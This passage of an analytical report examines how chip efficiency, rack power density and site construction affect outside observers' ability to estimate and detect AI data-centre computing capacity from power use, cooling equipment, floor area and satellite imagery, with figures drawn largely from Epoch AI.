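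A check is possible using the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in computing per watt:

**3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43 per year**

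This result gives the 40% figure little independent support, because Epoch AI derives most of its computing figures from power, so the result mostly reflects its own assumptions about chips. It is also imprecise. When Epoch AI varied its data at random to allow for errors, the growth in computing ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. With power growth held at 2.3 times a year, the implied efficiency gain could be anything from no gain to a factor of 2.2 a year.

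The two Colossus sites provide a better test, because the company disclosed their chip types and numbers. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents and an estimated 139 MW of IT power, or about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt. In June 2026, Colossus 2, with Blackwell chips, had about 1,175 per megawatt. This is 1.6 times as many, the same as the gain from the H100 to the B200 on the data sheets. The efficiency of the rest of the computing equipment therefore seems to have improved about as much as that of the chips, at least at these two sites.

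The annual rate implied by this improvement depends on the dates used. It is 32% from September 2024 to June 2026, but 53% if measured only to October 2025, by which time the first cluster at Colossus 2 had reached almost the same ratio. Between the release years of the two chip generations, 2022 and 2024, it is 26%. All three figures describe a single change of chip. Efficiency at any one company rises in steps, so a growth rate taken over a year or two mostly reflects how many steps fell within the period.

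### Peak efficiency and measured efficiency

All these rates use peak speed, which no training run achieves. What a developer gets for each watt is:

**actual performance per watt = peak performance per watt × utilisation ÷ share of rated power drawn**

New chips might improve less in practice than their data sheets suggest, because software takes time to catch up or because memory and networks fail to supply data quickly enough. For example, a chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed while drawing 80% of its rated power delivers half its peak performance per watt. If its successor has 1.6 times the peak efficiency but runs at 35% of its peak speed, also at 80% of its rated power, the real gain is 1.4 times. New chips might also do better than their data sheets suggest. Pilz and colleagues warn that their efficiency figures describe peak speed and peak power, and they assume 40% utilisation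 throughout when they estimate how large a system a training run needs.

The best evidence would be the energy used by the same training task on an A100, an H100 and a B200, measured at the socket. *MLPerf Power* (2024) presents a standard method for such measurements, covering systems from tiny devices to installations drawing megawatts. It also explains that results are hard to compare because AI systems run on very different hardware, from specialised accelerators to general-purpose processors, each with its own pattern of power use. A figure for one task on one system may therefore not apply to another.

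Older supercomputers provide some evidence that the trend is not an artefact of data sheets. The Top500 list ranks machines by their speed on a standard 64-bit benchmark, so they gain no advantage from using shorter number formats. Pilz and colleagues cite work by Benhari and colleagues in which the highest efficiency on the list rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, or 31% a year. These were mostly scientific machines running a task quite unlike AI training, so the agreement with the 30% from Nvidia's data sheets could be partly luck. Still, it makes it unlikely that real gains in AI training were close to zero.

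Peak speed can also understate progress, at least for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for "agentic inference", which means running models that carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Agentic inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which new hardware has improved along with raw speed. On these numbers, each unit of peak speed could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. The finding doesn't transfer directly to training. But a megawatt may now support considerably more AI activity than its FLOP/s would suggest, which is a problem for any agreement that tries to limit AI use through computing capacity.

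### Why the installed fleet lags behind the newest chip

A new chip has little effect on the average data centre until companies buy it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, accounted for about 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, and that Blackwell products accounted for 79% a year later. But Blackwell products made up only 39% of all spending since the start of 2023. The rest went on older or different designs, and many of those chips are still running.

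The chips people buy therefore improve unevenly. Epoch AI tracks performance per dollar, not per watt, but both depend on which chips people buy. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when nearly everyone was buying H100s, and then by close to 100% a year as Blackwell took over. Growth averaged 49% a year over the three years, so measuring only the first half would greatly understate it.

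The previous transition between chip generations was also slow. Pilz and colleagues found that the H100 first made up more than half of the total performance in their dataset in July 2024, about two years after its release. Older chips also remain useful for frontier work for years. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

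How far the fleet lags depends on how fast it is growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth is steady and nobody retires old chips, the average age of installed computing is

**1 ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 1.1 years**

If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the average chip in use would then be roughly one year's improvement behind the chips on sale, which would be about a third more efficient. If sales growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the average age would rise to about 2.5 years, and new chips would be nearly twice as efficient as the average. Slower sales growth would therefore widen the efficiency gap between old and new sites, even if chip design progressed at the same rate.

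An analyst estimating a country's total computing can reasonably use the fleet's average computing per watt. But the upper limit on what one unknown building could hold depends on the newest chip on sale, because a company or government trying to fit as much computing as possible behind a small power connection would want the most efficient chips it could get. That limit rises as soon as a newer chip ships, while the average follows a year or more later.

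### How long can the improvement continue?

Epoch AI names three main sources of recent progress: better chip designs, more transistors in the same area, and shorter number formats. Shorter formats can add little more, and neither can better cooling. Epoch AI estimates that facilities run by the biggest cloud companies use about 1.2 times as much power as their IT equipment alone, so eliminating cooling and all other overhead would give a one-time saving of only about 17%.

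The limits on the chips themselves are much further away. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum number of operations per joule for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit used in practically all current processors. A CMOS chip uses energy when its transistors switch, when signals charge the wires between them, and when current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. The paper calculates the limit by estimating the minimum energy for each of these and combining them. Its central estimate, for 4-bit arithmetic, is roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

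At 30% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 20 years, and at 40% it takes about 16. Counting from 2023, chips would reach the ceiling around 2040. The estimate is uncertain. Engineering difficulties or cost could slow progress long before chips reach the physical limit, and a different technology could exceed the ceiling, since the calculation applies only to CMOS. But people drafting an agreement today can't rely on physical limits to keep computing per megawatt steady. If the 30% rate continued for ten years, computing that takes 100 MW now would take about 7 MW.

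## Does floor area still indicate computing capacity?

Floor area is a weaker guide to computing capacity than power is, because the conversion also depends on power density:

**computing per square metre = power density × performance per watt**

Performance per watt rises by about 30% a year, and the power density of AI racks has recently risen faster than that. For the same amount of computing, the floor space under the racks therefore shrinks faster than the power they need. But racks cover only a small part of a data centre, and the few measurements of whole sites don't show a similar fall in building or land area.

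How well floor area indicates computing capacity depends on which area an analyst uses. Hall area is the floor area of the rooms where the racks stand. A building's footprint also includes electrical rooms, pumps, corridors and offices. Campus land adds the outdoor cooling plant, substations, generators, roads and any ground the owner is keeping for later. Satellite images show the footprint and the land, but usually not the hall area.

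### How much power goes into one rack

According to TechSpot, a typical data-centre rack uses 7 to 20 kW, and high-end GPU racks average 40 to 60 kW. Air-cooled H100 racks probably fall in the second range, though that range is a trade-press figure, not a manufacturer's specification. The server maker Supermicro gives an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The rack is 60 cm wide and 107 cm deep, and covers 0.64 m². Lenovo gives a similar figure of 136 kW for the GB300 version.

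The Vera Rubin NVL72 also has 72 GPUs but uses much more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack. Actual consumption may be lower, since engineers size cooling for the worst case. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that these racks are already running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia was making more than 1,000 of them a month by December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

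Kyber, the rack planned for Nvidia's later Rubin Ultra chips, has only been announced. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that it would use 600 kW and arrive in the second half of 2027 (Data Center Dynamics, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because one of its circuit boards was hard to manufacture (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*), but Nvidia denied the delay (Tu 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Nvidia originally used the name NVL576 for a single rack and now uses it for eight linked racks, so the 600 kW figure may not apply to what it eventually sells.

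The table shows how many racks of each kind use 10 MW, and how much computing they hold.

| Rack | Status | Power per rack | Racks in 10 MW | H100-equivalents in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-centre rack | in use | 10 kW | 1,000 | few or none |
| H100, air-cooled | in use | 40 to 60 kW | 170 to 250 | 7,700 |
| GB200 NVL72 | in use | 130 kW | 77 | 14,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | in use since 2026 | up to 227 kW | 44 | 26,000 |
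| Kyber | announced for 2027, possibly 2028 | 600 kW | 17 | 42,000 |

The last two computing figures are based on Nvidia's advance claims. Nvidia said that a Vera Rubin rack would have 3.3 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell rack, and that a Kyber rack would reach 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

If an H100 rack uses 50 kW, a Vera Rubin rack has about 15 times as much computing capacity. More of that gain comes from higher power per rack (a factor of 4.5) than from better performance per watt (a factor of 3.4). The H100 came out in 2022, so computing capacity per rack has roughly doubled every year.

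These counts exclude racks without AI chips. Supermicro (2026) sells a 5 MW unit with 1,152 Rubin GPUs in 16 racks, plus 12 racks for networking, storage and extra memory. Two of these units would total 10 MW and 56 racks, compared with 44 racks in the table.

Operators may also be able to run more racks on a power supply than the ratings suggest, because racks rarely all peak at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that software for shifting power between racks would let a 100 MW site run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Twenty of Supermicro's units would run about 23,000 on the same 100 MW. The two companies may count cooling and storage differently, so software probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

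### Heat still has to leave the building

Racks that draw 10 MW give off about 10 MW of heat, whether there are 1,000 of them or 17. The cooling plant has to remove all of that heat, and the substation and generators have to supply the same power. None of this equipment gets smaller when an operator fits the same load into fewer racks.

The 28 racks in Supermicro's 5 MW unit, for example, would cover about 18 m² if each were the size of a GB200 cabinet. The design also includes 5 MW of cooling towers, four coolant distribution units rated at up to 1.8 MW each, and transformers to step down the incoming supply.

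Liquid cooling makes this density possible by moving equipment out of the hall. An air-cooled hall needs space for airflow and air conditioners, but liquid cooling requires much less air-handling equipment because coolant distribution units, which contain pumps and heat exchangers, transfer most of the heat to the building's water. The outdoor plant still has to release the same amount of heat.

Liquid-cooled racks still release some heat into the hall's air. Of the 136 kW of heat from Lenovo's GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kW and air removes 18 kW, about as much as an ordinary rack produces. For buildings with no water cooling, Supermicro plans a 200 kW unit that transfers the heat of one Vera Rubin rack from liquid to air. The building's existing system then has to move that heat outside.

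Liquid cooling can change what the outdoor equipment looks like. Nvidia says it reduces dependence on chillers. Liquid can carry heat away at a higher temperature than air, and outside air can often cool warm water without refrigeration. An analyst might therefore see fewer chillers at a new site than at an old one of the same power. This matters because Epoch AI's cooling model relies on correctly identifying the type of equipment, as the early overestimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site showed.

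External cooling is a better sign of computing capacity than floor area because changes in chip efficiency affect both, but changes in power per rack affect only floor area. If an operator doubles the power of each rack and halves the number of racks, the racks need half the floor but the same cooling. If the operator switches to chips that are twice as efficient and keeps the computing and the power per rack constant, both floor area and cooling halve.

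However, cooling equipment is not always large. In Epoch AI's model, each 5.5-metre fan at Google Omaha corresponds to about 15 MW, so a 5 MW site might need only one smaller fan.

### Buildings and land have not followed the racks

Epoch AI measured the land area of three American sites by tracing the edge of the cleared ground in free satellite images and checked the results against published plans and reports. It counted adjacent substations but left out power plants further away. The table combines these areas with the sites' computing capacity.

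| Site | H100-equivalents | Main buildings | Whole site | Per m² of building | Per hectare of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 | 0.07 km² | 0.39 km² | 2.9 | 5,100 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,020,000 | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 2.8 | 2,900 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana (planned) | about 1,000,000 | unknown | 11 km² | unknown | about 900 |

The Federation of American Scientists reported 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, and the figure for that site counts each as one H100. The figure for Hyperion is hypothetical. It assumes that Meta builds the 1 GW it announced in 2025, that facility power is 1.2 times IT power, and that the chips are as efficient as Abilene's. Newer chips, or more power on the same land, would raise the ratio.

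Colossus 1 and Abilene have almost the same computing capacity per square metre of building, even though Abilene's chips are newer. Abilene gets about 1.7 times as much computing from each megawatt, but it has only about 2.3 kW of IT power per square metre, compared with about 4 kW at Colossus 1, so the two differences roughly cancel out. An analyst who expected buildings to become denser at the same rate as racks would have overestimated Abilene's capacity.

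Even at one site, the ratio of computing capacity to floor area can change quickly. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, or 1.4 per square metre. Its capacity then doubled in the same building with the same generation of chips.

Buildings don't shrink in proportion to the number of racks, because racks take up so little of the floor area. Each of Abilene's eight main buildings covers about 45,000 m² and has about 103 MW of IT power. At 130 kW per rack, that is enough for about 800 racks, which would cover 500 m², or roughly 1% of the building. Doubling this to allow for networking and storage racks gives 2%. The rest holds aisles, electrical rooms and pumps, and the size of much of that equipment depends on how much power the site uses, not on the number of racks.

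Colossus 1 has the most computing per hectare of land even though its chips are the oldest, and Hyperion, which isn't finished, would have the least. Three sites are too few to show a trend in land use, and the differences have more ordinary explanations. The main buildings take up only about 10% of Abilene's land. Land in rural Texas and Louisiana is presumably cheaper than an industrial plot in Memphis, so developers at the rural sites have less reason to build compactly and can keep land for expansion. On-site power plants also take up space, but both Abilene and Colossus 1 have gas turbines, so these can't fully explain the gap.

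It is often unclear which area an announcement refers to. Khazna gave the "footprint" of its 100 MW Ajman data centre as 100,000 m². If that is the building, Ajman has 1 kW per square metre, less than half of Abilene's figure. If it is the whole site, Ajman has 10 MW per hectare, more than four times Abilene's figure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the Hyperion site as almost the size of Manhattan, which covers about 59 km², but Epoch AI measured 11 km².

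### Which visible features still help

Substations and cooling equipment remain useful indicators of capacity because their size depends on power. In Memphis, the local utility had listed one substation at Colossus 1 at 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that another of about the same size would provide roughly 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. This worked partly because the utility had supplied a figure for comparison. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be hidden indoors, and power cables can run underground. Cooling is also hard to assess at some sites, such as Amazon buildings without visible fans.

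Building size can still rule out absurd estimates, but it doesn't identify a data centre by itself. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. That would help only if the analyst knew the type of rack, because a row of 20 could use 200 kW with ordinary racks or 4.5 MW with Vera Rubin racks.

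Refitting an old building can raise its computing capacity without changing its floor area, and sometimes without changing the equipment outside. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 ordinary racks and uses 10 MW. Replacing them all with GB200 racks would raise demand to 130 MW, so the operator would need far more cooling and a larger power connection. An observer could see that work outside, though the building would be no larger. But an operator who kept to 10 MW could install 77 GB200 racks, with about 14,000 H100-equivalents, and leave most of the hall empty. If the existing cooling plant could serve the new racks, neither the building nor the equipment around it would have to change.

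Some future sites may have no data hall. Nvidia has announced DSX POD, a design in which suppliers install Vera Rubin racks in containers at a factory and deliver them ready to connect. Each pod has seven racks, or about 1.6 MW at Supermicro's rating, and Nvidia expects deliveries to begin in early 2027. It says installation could take as little as 14 days, down from six months. Analysts could not date such a site by its steel frame and roof. The containers still need a site with power and cooling, so analysts would have to look for that equipment before the containers arrived.

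## Do efficiency gains make the largest AI sites harder to follow?

Efficiency gains have not made the largest AI sites harder to follow so far. Developers have used more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to save electricity, so the largest sites need more power every year and are easier to spot than in 2024. But the computing at these sites is growing faster than their power use suggests. Operators can also add a lot of computing capacity by putting new chips into an old building, without changing anything outside.

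### The largest sites need more power every year

The table shows which site had the most computing capacity on various dates, according to Epoch AI. The last column gives the highest IT power at any site on the same date, mostly from a separate Epoch AI series. The table leaves out two records that Meta's Prometheus site held for a few weeks each.

| Date | Site with the most computing | H100-equivalents | Its IT power | Highest IT power at any site |
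|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 237 MW | 237 MW |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 MW | 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 321 MW | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 626 MW | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 910 MW | 910 MW |
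| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,246 MW |

The computing record grew 18-fold in 27 months and the power record about fivefold. In trends fitted to the records up to mid-2026, computing doubles every seven months and power every ten, which implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.43 a year. The power trend is fitted to only six records, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its growth is 1.9 to 2.7 times a year.

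The result depends heavily on which site the comparison starts from. Google's Papillion site needed about 3 kW per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as Colossus 1. Measured from Colossus 1 in September 2024, computing at the leading site grew 15-fold and power grew ninefold, so power lagged computing by much less than in the first comparison.

Power use at the largest sites also rose before the current building boom. Epoch AI puts Summit, the leading system in 2019, at 13 MW and Colossus at 280 MW, even though Colossus did more than twice as much computing per watt.

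Power use has kept rising because budgets have grown. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed. It estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whichever chip is used. A developer who spends twice as much therefore gets about twice as many watts of equipment, and better efficiency only changes how much computing those watts do. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. As long as budgets grow at roughly that rate, a 30% annual gain in efficiency won't make the largest sites smaller.

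Like Colossus 2, Colossus 1 and Fairwater Atlanta have at times led on computing without leading on power. Colossus 1 took the computing record from Papillion in September 2024 with 59% of Papillion's power, and didn't lead on power until the following February. Fairwater Atlanta took the computing record in October 2025 and has never held the power record. In Epoch AI's November 2026 rankings, the same four sites are the top four on both measures, though in a different order. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia is fifth by power, with 473 MW, while Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma is fifth by computing, with less power.

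The overlap partly reflects the method, since most of the computing figures are derived from power. But a site with hundreds of megawatts is on the list either way, and anyone tracking the frontier can then look into its chips.

### Training runs have grown faster than sites

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year. If both rates applied to the same period, something else would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.5 a year.

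The two growth rates cover different periods, because the series for sites starts only in August 2024. The gap is wider over a longer period, since the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, half the fivefold rate for training compute. Training compute may have grown less than fivefold a year since 2024, which would make the recent gap smaller than a factor of 1.5.

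Longer training runs can fill some of the gap, but only temporarily. If they had to fill the whole gap, a factor of 1.5 a year, a 100-day run would grow to almost 340 days after three years. Few developers would want to wait that long for a model while better chips were coming out.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can also raise training compute without changing a site's listed capacity in H100-equivalents. If the switch doubled training compute, it would account for about 20 months of a gap that widens by a factor of 1.5 a year.

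A developer can also give a single run a larger share of a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so probably none of them could use all of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents for one run. But Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1. Developers can also link several sites, though Epoch AI says this is uncommon today.

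So site power is a better guide to who has the most computing capacity than to who is doing the largest training run. If training compute grew in step with the record for site power, at 2.3 times a year, it would grow 12-fold in three years. At five times a year, it grows 125-fold over the same period.

### How much computing will Google add at Omaha?

Growth in a site's power use can understate growth in its computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity at Google's Omaha site will grow by a factor of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while its IT power grows by a factor of only 1.7, from 237 to 395 MW.

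The projection doesn't include any replacement of chips in Google's older buildings. Each increase coincides with the opening of a new building.

| Building | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Added per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
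| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The projection therefore depends on the chips in two planned buildings whose land was cleared but still empty in May 2026. The newest chip that Epoch AI lists for Omaha is the TPU v7, which gives about 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Lake Mariner, so the last two rows must assume much more efficient chips.

They imply that computing per megawatt will grow by about 86% a year between the third building and the fifth. If it grew at the usual 30% a year, the whole site would reach about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Google's next chips could be exceptionally good, but 904,000 looks high.

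Epoch AI's projections for the Omaha site have changed a lot. The data behind its June 2026 trend in computing capacity showed the site reaching about 320,000 H100-equivalents in July 2027, apparently with the same five buildings. By September, the projected capacity had almost tripled and the projected date was a year later. The delay probably explains part of the increase, because Epoch AI's method assigns newer chips to buildings that open later.

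Satellite images will show whether Google builds the two buildings and how much cooling it installs. That will be enough to tell whether the site has 395 MW, but not whether it has 904,000 H100-equivalents or about 420,000, the total if the new buildings used the same chips as the third.

### New chips in old buildings

Epoch AI's published method infers a building's chips from the date it opened and has no rule for later replacements. If Google replaced the chips in the first two Omaha buildings with the type used in the third, the site would go from 199,000 to about 333,000 H100-equivalents on the same 237 MW. An analyst using the method would still list 199,000.

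Colossus 1 could gain even more from more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW, using a mix of H100, H200 and B200 chips. The same power would support about 400,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. It would support nearly 800,000 with Vera Rubin racks, if Nvidia's speed claims are right.

A chip upgrade that stays within a site's existing power supply may change nothing outside the building. US air-quality permits wouldn't reveal it either, because they cover generators and turbines, not chips. The new servers arrive by truck, as replacement parts do all year, so the deliveries may not stand out.

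An observer might notice that a building had stopped running while technicians replaced its racks. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running, and these could show idle fans. But an operator could refit one hall at a time and keep the others running, and a full shutdown could also be due to maintenance or a lack of customers. An old air-cooled hall might need new pipes and outdoor cooling units before it could take liquid-cooled racks, and that work would be easier to see than the rack replacement itself.

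The owner's costs give some idea of when refits will become common. Epoch AI estimates that a new site costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power, of which $26 million pays for servers and networks and $12 million for land, buildings and utilities. Suppose that new chips do *r* times as much computing per watt as the old ones. A new megawatt costs $38 million and adds *r* units of computing. Refitting an old megawatt costs only $26 million, but adds *r* − 1 units, because the old chips come out. The two options cost the same per unit of added computing when

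**26 ÷ (r − 1) = 38 ÷ r**

which gives *r* ≈ 3.2. Below that, it is cheaper to build. Refitting Colossus 1 with chips like those at Colossus 2 would cost more than twice as much per unit of added computing as building new capacity with the same chips. This may be why Colossus 1 still has H100s two years after it opened.

At an improvement of 30% a year, chips take about four and a half years to become 3.2 times as efficient. If Nvidia's claims are right, Vera Rubin racks are already more than 3.2 times as efficient as H100 racks. A refit may therefore be starting to make sense for owners of sites that opened in 2023 and 2024.

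This rough calculation leaves out the cost of converting old halls, which would delay refits. It also leaves out the resale value of the old chips and the time saved by not waiting for a new power connection, both of which would bring refits forward. If chips improve as quickly as assumed in the Omaha projection, refits will become attractive much sooner. The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power, and Google would have a strong reason to replace the first building's chips.

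### How much warning does construction give?

Observers can see new sites' capacity coming well before it is running. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, measured from the first visible land clearing or construction to when facility power reaches 1 GW.

Some developers give much less warning than two years. xAI started Colossus 2 with an existing warehouse of nearly a million square feet, which it bought in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing beside the warehouse to 28 February 2025. The first cluster was running by 19 October, less than eight months after the clearing. By mid-June 2026, fifteen and a half months after it, the site had 946 MW of IT power, which puts the whole facility above 1 GW.

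Early images of a site are also a poor guide to its eventual size. At Colossus 2, cleared land showed that something would be built next to a warehouse. The first good evidence of its scale was 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, which were in place by 8 September, six weeks before the first cluster started. The cooling for the second cluster was nearly complete in January 2026, and the cluster was running by April. So an observer may have a year or two to find a large site, but only weeks or months between seeing its cooling plant and the chips starting. Permits and company announcements, where they exist, can reveal the size earlier.

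Construction can also raise false alarms. Satellite images showed that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI now expects that site to be the largest in 2028, at 2,263 MW. Both the pause and the recovery were visible, so an observer who kept watching would have corrected the wrong date implied by the original plan.

Forecasts of the next record for site capacity have been decent but not precise. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 grew by a third before the end of November 2026. Epoch AI had expected that expansion, since the site's third building already had half a roof in June, but had forecast it for February 2027.

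Once a site is running, its computing can grow without any change in its power capacity, because the owner can replace the chips with more efficient ones or use the existing ones more. Sites typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity. If computing rises in line with consumption, going from the bottom to the top of that range increases computing by a third without installing anything, about as much as a year's improvement in chips. An electricity meter would detect the extra use, but not a refit that left consumption unchanged.

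A site's power therefore runs ahead of its computing during construction and lags behind it afterwards. So far, the lead during construction has mattered more at the frontier, because new sites and buildings have set the records. It will matter less if developers start to grow more through refits.

### What could stop the largest sites from growing?

The favourable case depends on one comparison:

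**growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency**

If efficiency improves by 30% a year and developers double the computing at their largest sites every year, those sites' power use grows by 54% a year. If developers increase computing by only 30% a year, power use doesn't grow.

The current pace of growth can't last long. If it continued at 2.3 times a year, the largest site would need about 15 GW by late 2029. That is about half the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, which was about 30 GW according to Epoch AI.

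There are already signs that power growth at the largest AI sites is slowing. Epoch AI has identified three sites that should set power records in 2028, but each would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. A trend line with a break after the latest record gives growth of 1.5 times a year from then on. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence at most, because it rests on five planned expansions. The data may also be missing some sites, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started. A developer as fast as xAI could start building in 2027 and still set a record in 2028.

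Growth in computing is expected to slow less than growth in power. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and the power series lists 1,676 MW for the site at that date. Hyperion would then have 2.5 times the computing of Colossus 2 in November 2026, on 1.3 times the power. As at Omaha, these figures depend on guesses about future chips and could be just as far off. If they are right, power will show only a small part of the growth in computing at the frontier over the next year, although Hyperion itself would still be too large to miss.

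Developers are still proposing very large sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the power proposed for sites above 100 MW in the first half of 2026 kept up with the record level of 2025. North America's share fell from 80% to 64%, which will make tracking harder for analysts who rely on American permits. The largest proposed sites would generate all their own electricity, so they wouldn't need the transmission lines that help analysts find other sites, but power plants of that size are hard to hide.

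Money could run short before electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would need outside finance. But in a later study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

If budgets levelled off, developers would still have to replace old chips, and the new ones would be more efficient. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, a site that stayed at 1,246 MW could double its computing capacity in a little over two and a half years. Satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling plant throughout.

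## How long does a site of fixed computing capacity stay detectable?

As chips become more efficient, a site of fixed computing capacity needs less power, until observers can no longer tell it from other buildings. The best published estimate of this detection floor is about 10 MW. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, computing that takes 130 MW on H100s would need less than 10 MW after roughly ten years. Some proposed agreements set thresholds so low that a site at the threshold has never needed enough power to stand out.

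### What an observer can see at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten examined what satellites and electricity records would reveal about sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so the sites draw about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW. But an H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kW, so 10 MW runs only about 7,700 of them. The power levels matter more than the chip counts because the size of the cooling equipment depends on power.

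A 10 MW site would normally have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building could be as small as 2,000 m², and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of the smaller ones do.

That 3% is still 30,000 of every million small buildings, so a cooling tower alone is weak evidence of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a 10 MW site to have tall cooling arrays on the ground, unlike the compact units on some roofs. But the array may be small, perhaps a single large fan, since one can serve about 15 MW in the cooling model Epoch AI uses.

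At 1 MW, standard designs from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. At 100 kW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with a few air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Photographs from aircraft show more detail than satellite images, but the extra detail doesn't help distinguish a data centre from other buildings with the same equipment.

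Electricity records become less useful over the same range. A data centre has a high, flat load, while most shops and offices use much less power at night. A flat 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated 10,275 MW between them. At 100 kW, the load could belong to any of millions of businesses.

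The table adds the number of data centres that inspectors would have to consider at each size.

| Power | H100s it can run | Typical cooling equipment | Who else has it, or a similar load | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,700 | cooling towers, large water-cooled chillers | factories, cryptocurrency mines, very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | 770 | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | no direct estimate |
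| 100 kW | 77 | ordinary air-conditioning units | a large share of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from *Compute at Scale* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the estimate misses some Chinese sites and some data centres that companies run for themselves. The estimate also predates most of the boom in AI data-centre construction.

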